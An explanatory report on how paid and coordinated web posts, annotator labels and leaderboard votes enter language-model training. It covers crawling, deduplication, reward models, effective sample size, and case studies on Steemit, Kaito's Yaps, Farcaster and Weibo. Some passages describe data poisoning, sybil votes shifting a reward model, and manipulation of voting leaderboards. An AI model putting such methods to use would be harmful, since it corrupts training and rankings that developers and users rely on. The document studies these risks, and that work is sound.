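# Paid and coordinated content in AI training data and human feedback

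## How web text and human ratings become training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from trillions of words, most of them from the public web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, relying partly on people who write sample answers or judge which of two answers is better. Developers never meet most of the people whose writing and opinions they use. Some of these people receive money or cryptocurrency tokens for what they post, rate or label, and some follow the same instructions as many others. How much this affects the finished model depends on how the material gets in and what developers do to it.

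### From a forum comment to a pretraining corpus

When someone recommends a brand of bicycle lock on a public cycling forum, a crawler has to fetch the page before a model can learn from the comment. A crawler is a program that visits web addresses and stores what it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs one and publishes the results as a free archive, from which many developers build their pretraining corpora (the text on which models first train). Each crawl covers only part of the web, so a forum thread that one crawl misses may turn up in a later one. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawl of 7 to 20 August captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion addresses new to the archive.

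Developers also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that the European Union's AI Act requires, lists text from Common Crawl and pages collected by the company's crawler GPTBot, including "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl and a crawler called ClaudeBot. Each company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Both companies say their crawlers obey robots.txt, the file in which a site owner can refuse crawlers, and stay out of password-protected pages. These crawlers could therefore collect the lock comment if the forum is open to readers without an account and its owner has not opted out.

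Outsiders cannot easily establish what a company then does with a given page. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the EU disclosures by a research group in Dublin, found that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the websites it crawls. The detailed evidence comes from open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts, covering a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that was released with its training data and the code that prepared it. OpenAI and Anthropic also report filtering and deduplication, but their exact steps may differ.

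The archive stores each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text with a tool that discards menus, footers and similar clutter. Comments are usually ordinary text in the HTML, and most of them survived when Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The output for the cycling forum is one document containing the opening post, the lock comment and the other replies. The Olmo team then cut the collection down as follows.

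| Step | What the step removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus, footers, page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive or non-English text | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical documents | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Long passages that recur across documents | 9.7 billion |
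| Sampling by topic and quality | Documents outside the final mix | 3.15 billion |

The rules in the second row apply almost entirely to whole documents. The lock comment is removed if the thread around it contains a common spam phrase or too many symbols, and kept if the thread is a lively discussion in good English, whatever the comment's own merits. None of the filters that the Olmo team describes uses information about who wrote a passage.

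Deduplication removes repeated text, which accumulates because crawlers revisit sites and sites copy one another. For exact copies, the team computed a short code, or hash, from each document's text and kept one document per code. For near-copies, it used MinHash, which gives each document a compact fingerprint. Documents that share many word sequences tend to get matching fingerprints. The team kept the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies. Finally, it searched within documents for any passage of 500 bytes or more that also appeared elsewhere. These three checks would mostly miss a forty-word recommendation pasted into a thousand different threads, because each thread is a separate document and the comment, at roughly 240 bytes, is too short for the last check. Rewording each copy would make detection even harder.

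Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research that used the number of copies of a document as a weak sign of its quality. This makes sense if many site owners separately thought the text worth copying, but much less sense if one party placed the copies. The Olmo team discarded this signal when it removed duplicates, and later repeated selected documents according to a quality score instead.

Other developers use much the same steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact duplicates early, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and only then applied its list of spam and adult sites. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) started with rule-based cleaning, then ran MinHash, and finished with two filtering models that its developers had adapted from the Qwen series of language models.

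The Olmo team scored the quality of pages with a small classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples included ELI5, a set of answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms, and WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. A page therefore scores well when it resembles a helpful forum answer or a chatbot reply. The score is a reasonable proxy for useful writing, but it doesn't show why someone wrote the page. The team sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands and sampled more heavily from the better bands. Common Crawl text made up 76.1% of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.

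Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in this mix. The lock comment contributes perhaps fifty tokens, about one part in 120 billion, and will rarely have a noticeable effect on its own. A recommendation that recurs across many threads has more influence. The training procedure cannot distinguish comments from many cyclists who each tried the lock from comments that were all paid for by a manufacturer.

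### From one judgement to a tuned model

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on instruction data, which pairs prompts with the kind of answer they want. People write some of these pairs, and other models write many of the rest. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of real-world knowledge work, and it also generated synthetic data with earlier models such as GPT-5.6. Suppose an annotator, a person paid to label data or judge model answers, receives the question "How should I lock my bike in a city?" and writes a good reply. At this stage, the model is trained to imitate her reply, which reflects her view of what makes a reply good.

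She then sees the same question with two answers from the model, A and B, and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. A collection of such records is called preference data. It may also contain rankings of several answers, or scores for a single one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating these records as ground truth, because people choose under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

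No developer can ask a person about every answer that a model produces during training. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to predict which answers people will prefer. For any prompt and answer it returns a single number, r. The standard link between these numbers and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

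P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. It therefore predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training reverses this calculation: the developer starts with the choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable, which in practice means minimizing the sum of −log P over all records. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If one operator then adds twenty votes for B through twenty accounts, the count becomes 73 to 47, the best-fitting gap falls to 0.44, and the predicted preference for A drops to 61%. Summing over records is sound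 only if each choice is a separate piece of evidence about what people prefer. The formula therefore overcounts the operator's twenty votes, which are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The theoretical literature makes the same assumption explicitly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard procedure as a plain average of n annotators' choice probabilities, each with a weight of 1/n. An operator with twenty annotator accounts would have a combined weight of 20/n. The classical version goes further and, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out, assumes that all annotators share a single underlying reward function, so it treats disagreement among them as noise.

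Real preferences do not fit this very well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's choices can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and that different annotators can want different things. The second problem matters more here because pooling the choices hides it. A result of 73 to 27 can come from a hundred people who each lean moderately towards A, or from 73 who always choose A and 27 who always choose B. The reward model fits the same gap in both cases, even if the 27 were acting on instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such a procedure can work like a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against each other, and can give them a reason to misreport their preferences.

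In the final tuning, the assistant model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the field's common formula, which maximizes the average reward minus a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty limits how much a mistaken reward model can change the assistant, but it does not correct the mistake. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It has the same difficulty with pooled choices because it uses the same pairs.

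Human preference is one of several training inputs. The Olmo 3 models went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relied largely on rewards a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Commercial developers still collect human preferences. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "human-preference data" in the post-training of its Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic lists preference data used in reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 5. Neither company discloses how much it uses, so outsiders do not know how heavily human choices weigh in these models.

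### Who supplies the judgements

Developers have the most control over data from hired annotators. In its system card for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic describes partnerships with data work platforms, which engage workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company requires fair compensation and safe working practices in its contracts. The developer pays the platform, which pays the worker, often by the number of tasks completed. In return, the developer expects the worker to read both answers and choose between them personally, but the saved choice does not show whether the worker did so.

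Ordinary chatbot users also supply judgements when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. They are not paid for this, and many of them pay the developer for a subscription. Under Anthropic's terms, the company may also train on the chat itself when a user gives feedback through these buttons. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT unless the user opts out, and Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps, with consent where the law requires it. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, so it does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly, and a developer has to treat it as a rating or pair it with other data. Using these clicks as feedback also assumes that a hundred approving accounts belong to a hundred satisfied people. None of the three companies describes a check on this in its EU disclosure, though the EU's template does not require one.

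Voters on public leaderboards are the third source. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, works. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes for the better answer. Voters aren't paid, but they get to use leading models at the site's expense and may enjoy comparing them. Developers have more at stake, since a high rank is good publicity. The site's operators have also released conversations with the votes attached, in the same form as the preference data that companies buy from annotators.

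The ranking also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Hiding the models' names is meant to keep votes honest, although the same paper shows in simulation that a determined voter can often work out which model is which. Hiding names also addresses only bias towards a name. It doesn't show whether two votes came from two people, and the formula gives each vote the same weight either way.

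## What makes content incentivized and coordinated

Incentivized coordinated content means posts, votes, ratings or labels that people produce for a reward and that are not independent of one another, because a common instruction, payer, operator or tool shapes them. Either property can occur without the other. Coordination can make votes from twenty accounts reflect a single opinion, whether one person runs all the accounts (known as sybils), a company pays twenty people to follow a script, or twenty strangers copy the same chatbot.

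| | Coordinated | Not coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | A manufacturer pays fifty cyclists to recommend its lock, using one list of talking points | A magazine pays a reviewer a fixed fee and prints whatever she concludes |
| Unrewarded | Fans agree to flood a poll with votes for their favorite singer | A cyclist recommends the lock she uses |

Schemes that pay users in tokens for their posts belong in the top-left cell when the payer also steers the topic or the wording.

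Coordination is harder to define than incentives. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers and found no agreed definition. Some researchers require a shared intent. Others look for a "surprising lack of independence" among users, which suits training data better. Twenty annotators who paste in the same chatbot's answer have no common goal and may not know of one another, but their labels contain the same mistakes. Cyclists who each test a good lock will also agree about it, so agreement is surprising only when it exceeds what the facts explain. That excess is difficult to measure because the field has no standard baseline for how much agreement to expect without coordination.

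Coordinated content can be honest or dishonest, and harmful or harmless. Facebook popularized the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 for groups that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate, as do Mannocci and colleagues. For example, hate groups can organize under their real names, and some Arab Spring protesters hid their names to escape surveillance.

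### Spam, poisoning and other neighbors

Spam is unwanted content in bulk, and a single sender can produce it without paying anyone. A paid recommendation that answers a cyclist's question is not spam in the usual sense. Search optimization adapts pages to rank well in search engines. A shop can do this alone on its own site, but it produces incentivized coordinated content if it pays fifty bloggers to praise it in similar words. Astroturfing, the false appearance of grassroots support, is closer to incentivized coordinated content, but it depends on deceiving an audience and unpaid volunteers can do it.

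Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. One person can attempt it with one web page. A manufacturer that pays for forum comments usually wants customers, and any effect on a model is a by-product. Random annotator errors, such as occasional wrong clicks by tired annotators, point in different directions and largely cancel out as the number of annotators grows, but errors that come from a shared script don't.

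Model collapse is a decline in generative models that train on the output of earlier models. It can happen without anyone paying for content or giving instructions. The textbook demonstration uses a bell curve instead of language. A researcher draws n numbers from the true curve, estimates its mean and spread, draws n new numbers from the estimated curve, discards the old ones and repeats. Each round adds a sampling error to the errors from earlier rounds. Eventually the spread shrinks towards zero, so rare values disappear, and the estimated mean drifts away from the true mean.

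How far model collapse threatens real models depends partly on how the term is defined. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, and another group disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data after each generation, but they take the loss of rare material more seriously.

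Other work is less reassuring. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that keeping the old data only delays it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a developer who keeps all the data but cannot tell real from generated. It derives a condition for avoiding collapse that can hold even as the real share approaches zero, but only for the bell-curve problem. Paid participants can also add generated text to the training data by submitting a model's text as their own, and a developer who believes a person wrote it has no reason to exclude it.

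### Four kinds of integrity

Complaints about the "integrity" of training data can refer to any of four properties, and data can lose one while keeping another.

| Property | Meaning | Example of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The content is correct | A cyclist writes her own sincere review and gets the lock's weight wrong |
| Authorship | The person credited with the content produced it | An annotator submits her brother's careful, correct labels |
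| Independence | Each item is a separate piece of evidence | Fifty people repeat a true claim from one press release |
| Representativeness | The mix matches the people or the usage that the developer wants to model | Genuine pages from gambling sites crowd out everyday language |

The gambling example comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Developers build a model's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pieces of text that most often appear together, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it is common in the text they use. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the team's experts classed 46.6% of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters as polluted, most of them related to gambling or pornography. From the tokens' ranks, the team estimated that the name of one adult-film performer appeared about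 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". They could not check this estimate against OpenAI's data, which is closed. In mC4, a public web corpus that they could check by hand, 2.14% of the Chinese text was polluted. These figures are evidence that the data has become less representative, but they don't show who placed the pages or whether anyone was paid.

### Measuring lost independence

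Statisticians measure lost independence with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a given number of correlated ones. Suppose n people rate an answer, each rating has variance σ², and the average correlation between two people's ratings is r. The variance of the mean rating is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent ratings it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

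effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is zero, 1,000 ratings count as 1,000 independent ones. If r is 0.01, they count as 1,000/10.99, or about 91. If r is 0.1, they count as 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Collecting more ratings of the same kind soon stops helping, because they can never count as more than 1/r independent ratings. When r is 0.1, even 10,000 ratings count as slightly fewer than ten.

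The correlation of 0.01 is an average over almost half a million pairs of people, so it can come from a small group whose answers always match. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 raters give whatever answer a payer dictates and the other 900 judge independently. About 1% of the pairs are perfectly correlated, so r is about 0.01 and the effective sample size is about 92. If the developer could identify the 100 and count them as one rater, it would have 901 independent ratings. Most of the loss in effective sample size therefore comes from giving the payer's single opinion a tenth of the total weight.

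The formula covers only the loss of precision. A payer also biases the result in a chosen direction, as the operator with twenty accounts did in the Bradley–Terry example. A larger sample with the same share of paid votes would be just as biased.

For questions with a right answer, r should measure the correlation between people's errors, since correct answers coincide anyway. Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven companies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority vote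 of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

Human annotators share errors too, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but the estimate uses random draws from pooled labels and doesn't track individual annotators. A set of labels can be highly accurate and still contain very little independent evidence. In a separate test, where the nine models chose the better of two answers, their majority was right 92.7% of the time, with an effective sample size of 2.

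Counting such votes separately can change a conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which ten models cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. A test that treats every vote as independent yields a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. A test that treats each pair as one observation yields 1.52, which falls short. Using a variety of models and prompts helps only partly. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 votes provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes.

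### Hard cases

If fifty bloggers review a product for a reward and follow the sponsor's talking points, their reviews are incentivized and coordinated, even if each blogger discloses the sponsorship. If the sponsor left each of them free to criticize the product, the reviews are only incentivized. Disclosure gives a developer something to filter on, but text extraction may drop the notice, for example if it is a badge in the page's header.

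Unpaid campaigns fall outside the definition, even when they are well organized. Mannocci and colleagues recount that in June 2020, teenagers on TikTok inflated the expected turnout for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa by reserving tickets they did not plan to use. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign under its rules, because it used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users. Treating the reservations as separate signs of interest would still have been a mistake, because correlation reduces the effective sample size equally whether the participants are fans or employees.

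Paid fact-checkers share an employer and a set of rules. If the rules define what counts as evidence and each checker examines a claim separately, their agreement comes mostly from the facts. But if the employer circulates the verdicts in advance, their output is incentivized coordinated content even when every verdict is true. Coordination is a matter of degree, and ordinary annotation involves some too, since developers give annotators written guidelines and one ambiguous rule can mislead everyone who follows it. The label does not by itself mean that the content is bad.

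Annotators who submit a language model's answers as their own can make a dataset worse even when the model is more accurate than they are. Developers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. If five annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five copy the same model, and it is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the wrong answers look certain because all five agree. Copying is harder to defend with preference data, because the developer wants to know what the annotator prefers, and no outside standard can make the model's answer a more accurate report of that.

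### Cyborg propaganda

Real people can also post political messages that a machine wrote for them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which large numbers of verified human accounts post machine-written versions of a central message in sync. In their account, an organizer sends a directive through an app, for instance to oppose a tax bill. A language model rewrites it in each participant's style, and the participant approves the post with a couple of taps. The app tracks the reactions, and the organizer uses them to adjust the next directive. Platforms could search for the phrases that older campaigns tended to repeat, but these posts vary in wording and come from genuine accounts.

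Many of the tools for coordinating content already exist. Act.IL, an app active until 2022, organized civilians to amplify political messages. Investigative reporting from 2026 describes LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes a different comment for each user and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content at scale. For other products, Kunst and colleagues rely on marketing material, which they treat as evidence of what the sellers say they can do.

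The paper is conceptual and does not measure how many such posts exist or whether they persuade anyone. Its warning about AI training is also conjecture. It cites experiments in which researchers deliberately put medical misinformation or harmful examples into training data, and infers that a long political campaign could bias later models in a similar way, but none of those experiments tested politically coordinated posts from real accounts.

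Kunst and colleagues also give the case in favor. People whom platforms rarely amplify might pool their influence much as workers do in a union, and a language model could help people who struggle to express their opinions persuasively. They think this defense would work only if poorly funded groups could use the tools on equal terms, participants could see who was behind a directive and substantially change the text, and the operator was publicly accountable. In their view, the commercial systems meet none of these conditions.

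If a participant agrees with the message, her post in the training data is real evidence that one more person supports it, but not that thousands of people arrived at the argument separately or talk like this. Some of these systems may offer money or game-like rewards, and posts made for those rewards meet the definition. Posts by volunteers are coordinated but unrewarded, even if a political client pays the platform.

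### Harm without intent

People who pay for content can affect a model without intending to. The lock manufacturer wants to sell locks, but its comments still make the lock look more popular in the corpus than it is among cyclists. Gambling sites presumably weren't trying to affect GPT-4o's Chinese, but when Zhang and colleagues asked the model to explain polluted tokens, it succeeded with 43.7% of them, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. They suspect that these phrases appeared often in pretraining but almost never in later training.

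Rewards may also change the kind of text that people write. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four small language models on posts from X (formerly Twitter). Their "junk" posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while the comparison posts were over 100 tokens long and had none. Llama 3 8B answered 72.1% of school science questions correctly after training on only the comparison posts, and 57.2% after training on only the junk posts. Further training on ordinary data repaired only part of the damage. A scheme that pays for engagement could plausibly encourage junk posts like these, but Xing and colleagues did not select paid posts, and they limit their claim to data from X.

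Their results also support the opposite view, that corpora can absorb a lot of such material. When junk made up 20% of the mix, accuracy on the science questions was 71.2%, and the overall score for understanding long texts did not change. Much rewarded and coordinated work is also useful. Developers pay annotators to apply shared rules so that an assistant behaves consistently, and a company's technical writers follow a style guide to keep its manuals consistent.

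Removing all paid writing would do harm. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that chatbots can answer from web pages without sending readers to them, so publishers lose advertising revenue and subscriptions. They fear that some publishers would then write less or stop, leaving models with poorer text to learn from. This is a forecast rather than a finding. They consider paying people who write for the web as one remedy.

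## What happens to posting when a platform or token pays for it

Some platforms pay ordinary users for what they write, usually in cryptocurrency. In a typical post-to-earn scheme, the platform or a sponsor sets aside a pool of money or tokens, software scores each account's posts, and each account receives a share of the pool based on its score. The software can only score what it can observe, such as likes, replies, followers or the wording of a post. Participants therefore have a reason to produce whatever raises their scores, whether or not it benefits readers.

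Steemit, a blogging site that keeps its posts on a public blockchain, is an early example. In August 2018 it issued about 53,800 of its STEEM tokens a day for posts, divided according to the votes each post received in its first seven days. The author kept 75% of a post's reward, and its voters split the rest. A post with a thousandth of the total vote would have earned about 54 STEEM, or roughly $135 at the median exchange rate for that year up to August, and its author would have kept about $101. Votes were weighted in proportion to the voter's stake in the site, so an author could profit by buying votes from a large stakeholder if they cost less than the author's share of the extra reward.

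Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, analyzed 539 million operations by 1.12 million Steemit users between March 2016 and August 2018. More than 16% of token transfers went to accounts they suspected were voting bots, and large stakeholders lent their voting weight to these bots for a profit. The 16% is a share of transfers, not an estimate of how many votes authors bought. New registrations rose and fell with the price of STEEM, which suggests money drew many users in.

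### Kaito and the ban on X

Post-to-earn schemes later spread to X under the name "InfoFi", short for information finance. The best-known was Yaps, which the company Kaito launched in December 2024, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars (2025). Users connected an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Kaito's software awarded them points for posts about crypto. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* reports that an account's standing also depended on how many influential accounts followed it. At first, people collected points hoping Kaito would exchange them for tokens, which it did in February 2025. Bankless reported that a few of the top posters earned as much as $200,000 to $300,000 for less than three months of posting.

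Other crypto projects used Kaito's rankings to distribute their own rewards. Sonic Labs awarded points for posts "highlighting Sonic's technology, ecosystem, and vision" and converted the points into its S token. Crypto Content Creator Campus' *2 Days to Go* (2025) announced that the organizers of an event in Lisbon were offering $5,000 in rewards for posts about it. In both campaigns, the sponsor chose the subject and paid for attention to it, so the posts are incentivized coordinated content even if every participant wrote in their own words.

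Kaito tried to discourage spam. One sponsor, Lumiterra, told participants that Kaito weighted engagement by the reputation of the accounts involved, ignored posts below a minimum level, and used a language model to judge whether a post was insightful and original. But according to Blockworks, early users claimed to have earned hundreds of points by repeating the word "reply". Using a language model to judge posts may also have favored participants who used one to write them.

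On 15 January 2026, X banned apps that reward people for posting, known as InfoFi, and cut off their access to its API, which lets outside software connect to the platform. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company did this because InfoFi had led to a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi crypto* (2026). He expected the site to improve once the people running bots realized they were no longer being paid.

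Kaito then announced that it would end Yaps and its paid leaderboards and move to a more conventional marketing service in which brands choose the creators they work with. Its founder, Yu Hu, said Kaito had spent a year trying tighter eligibility rules, higher thresholds, filters and different incentives, but that low quality and spam had largely persisted across the crypto world. He partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival schemes with weaker thresholds or none. Hu had a commercial interest in defending his filters, which makes his admission somewhat more credible. Neither he nor Bier gave a figure for how much of the spam came from paid accounts.

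Press coverage of the ban cited a figure of 7.75 million automated crypto posts in one day. The figure comes from Ki Young Ju, founder of the crypto data company CryptoQuant. Live Bitcoin News' *CryptoQuant Founder Calls Out X for Targeting Crypto Content Over Bots* (2026) reproduces his post of 10 January, in which he wrote that bots had generated 7,754,367 posts the day before, up 1,224%. He did not explain how he had separated bots from people, and he did not mention InfoFi. Spirkovski later wrote, in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*, that Ju's firm had attributed the increase to InfoFi activity.

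The 7.75 million count probably includes posts by people as well as bots. MEXC's *CryptoQuant CEO Slams X Platform Over Bot Spam Crisis and Crypto Content* (2026) describes the total only as "crypto-related posts" and attributes it to a CryptoQuant tool called Radar. X also has a tool called Radar, which tracks the volume of posts on a chosen keyword (Social Media Today, 2024). Ju may well have used X's tool, though this is unconfirmed. If he did, the count includes every post that matched the keyword.

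An increase of 1,224% implies a baseline of about 586,000 posts, although Ju did not say what period he was comparing with. A thirteenfold jump suggests some kind of automation. But Yaps had been running for more than a year by then, and a steady reward scheme doesn't readily explain a sudden spike. The figure is reasonable evidence that posts about crypto surged, but it doesn't reliably show how many came from bots or earned a reward.

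### Token rewards on Farcaster

Farcaster, a smaller social network that resembles X, allows a better test. Its users can link cryptocurrency wallets to their accounts, and payments to those wallets appear on a public blockchain. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combined the network's 165 million posts and replies with the payment records of 574,829 users who had linked a wallet.

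Several reward schemes operated on the network during the study. Users could tip one another in various tokens. They could also nominate an author to receive DEGEN, a token from outside developers, by replying with an amount, such as "100 $DEGEN". MOXIE, another outside token, rewarded users under a published formula that added up their posts, replies and the tokens they had locked away. Farcaster itself made weekly payments of $1 to $300 in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, to accounts that ranked well under an undisclosed formula.

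Active users are more likely to earn rewards, so Yang and colleagues matched recipients with non-recipients whose accounts had a similar age, activity and history of other rewards. They then compared how each group's weekly activity changed between the four weeks before the first reward and the four weeks after it, a method called difference-in-differences. If recipients went from 10 posts a week to 16 while their matches went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the reward would be four extra posts a week. This is only valid if the two groups' activity was changing in parallel beforehand, which the team checked week by week. Matching left between 2,257 and 16,817 pairs for each type of reward, so the causal results come from far fewer people than the full dataset contains.

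A first DEGEN reward increased posting, whether it came as a tip or through nominations. Tips in MOXIE and in a third token, HIGHER, had the same effect, but tips in USDC did not. Formula-based MOXIE rewards were also followed by more posts, but recipients and non-recipients had already been diverging, so the rewards may not have been the cause.

Yang and colleagues measured quality by likes and reposts. Likes rose with only two of the eight reward types, DEGEN tips and Farcaster's own USDC payments. Reposts rose with none, and the algorithmic rewards (those that software distributes) reduced them. The team suspects that recipients aimed for quantity or quick reactions instead of posts worth reposting.

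The paper also reports about 13 additional weekly posts per DEGEN reward and about 57 additional replies per MOXIE reward, but these figures come from a regression on the logarithm of the number of rewards, so each further reward adds less than the one before. If the logarithm is natural, going from one DEGEN reward to two adds an estimated 12.7 × ln 2, or about 9 posts a week, while going from ten to eleven adds only about 1. The 57 replies match the paper's estimate for replies that recipients received, not replies they wrote. The regression also compares people who earned many rewards with people who earned few. Since MOXIE's formula paid for posts and replies, some of the activity probably led to the rewards rather than resulting from them.

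Even the matched comparison does not measure the total effect of paying for posts. It estimates the effect of receiving a reward on a platform where nearly everyone could try for one. If the prospect of payment made recipients and non-recipients alike post more, that increase would cancel out. The team also adjusted for other activity after the reward, such as likes given, which the reward may itself have changed.

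Token payments are also an unreliable sign of human approval. Two bots sent 92.4% of the HIGHER tips, usually trivial sums triggered by a reply or a lottery draw, so most of the tips can't be treated as separate votes for good content.

### Paying for approved corrections on Weibo

The Chinese social network Weibo lets users attach corrections and context to other people's posts through its Annotations feature, and pays for these only after reviewing them. Since 7 May 2025, it has offered 5 to 50 yuan for an approved annotation, depending on how misleading the original post was, how far it had spread, and how timely and useful the annotation was. Only the first approved annotation on a post qualifies, and each account can earn rewards for at most three a day. If the original post made advertising money, Weibo may also give that money to the annotator.

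For *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 42,853 annotations from 2023 to 2026. They used the 90 days before payments began to forecast what the next 90 days would have looked like without payments. The forecast extends the earlier trend and accounts for weekday patterns and how one day's level carries over to the next.

| Daily measure | Before | After | Forecast without payments | Gap (90% interval) |
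|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +139.5% (+84.5% to +220.4%) |
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +70.9% (+34.9% to +118.2%) |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | −0.001 (−0.239 to +0.240) |
| Annotations on display | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −16.5% (−38.0% to +18.6%) |
| Engagement per annotation, logarithm | 1.73 | 1.28 | 2.73 | −1.46 (−1.90 to −1.00) |

The number of annotations was more than double the forecast, and the number of contributors rose most in the early weeks. Quality stayed on trend, but the interval includes a fall of almost a quarter of a point. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scored quality by rating each annotation for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. In a test on 150 annotations, it agreed with human ratings 83% of the time but was much less reliable on the rarer scores, so it could have missed an increase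 in unusually poor annotations.

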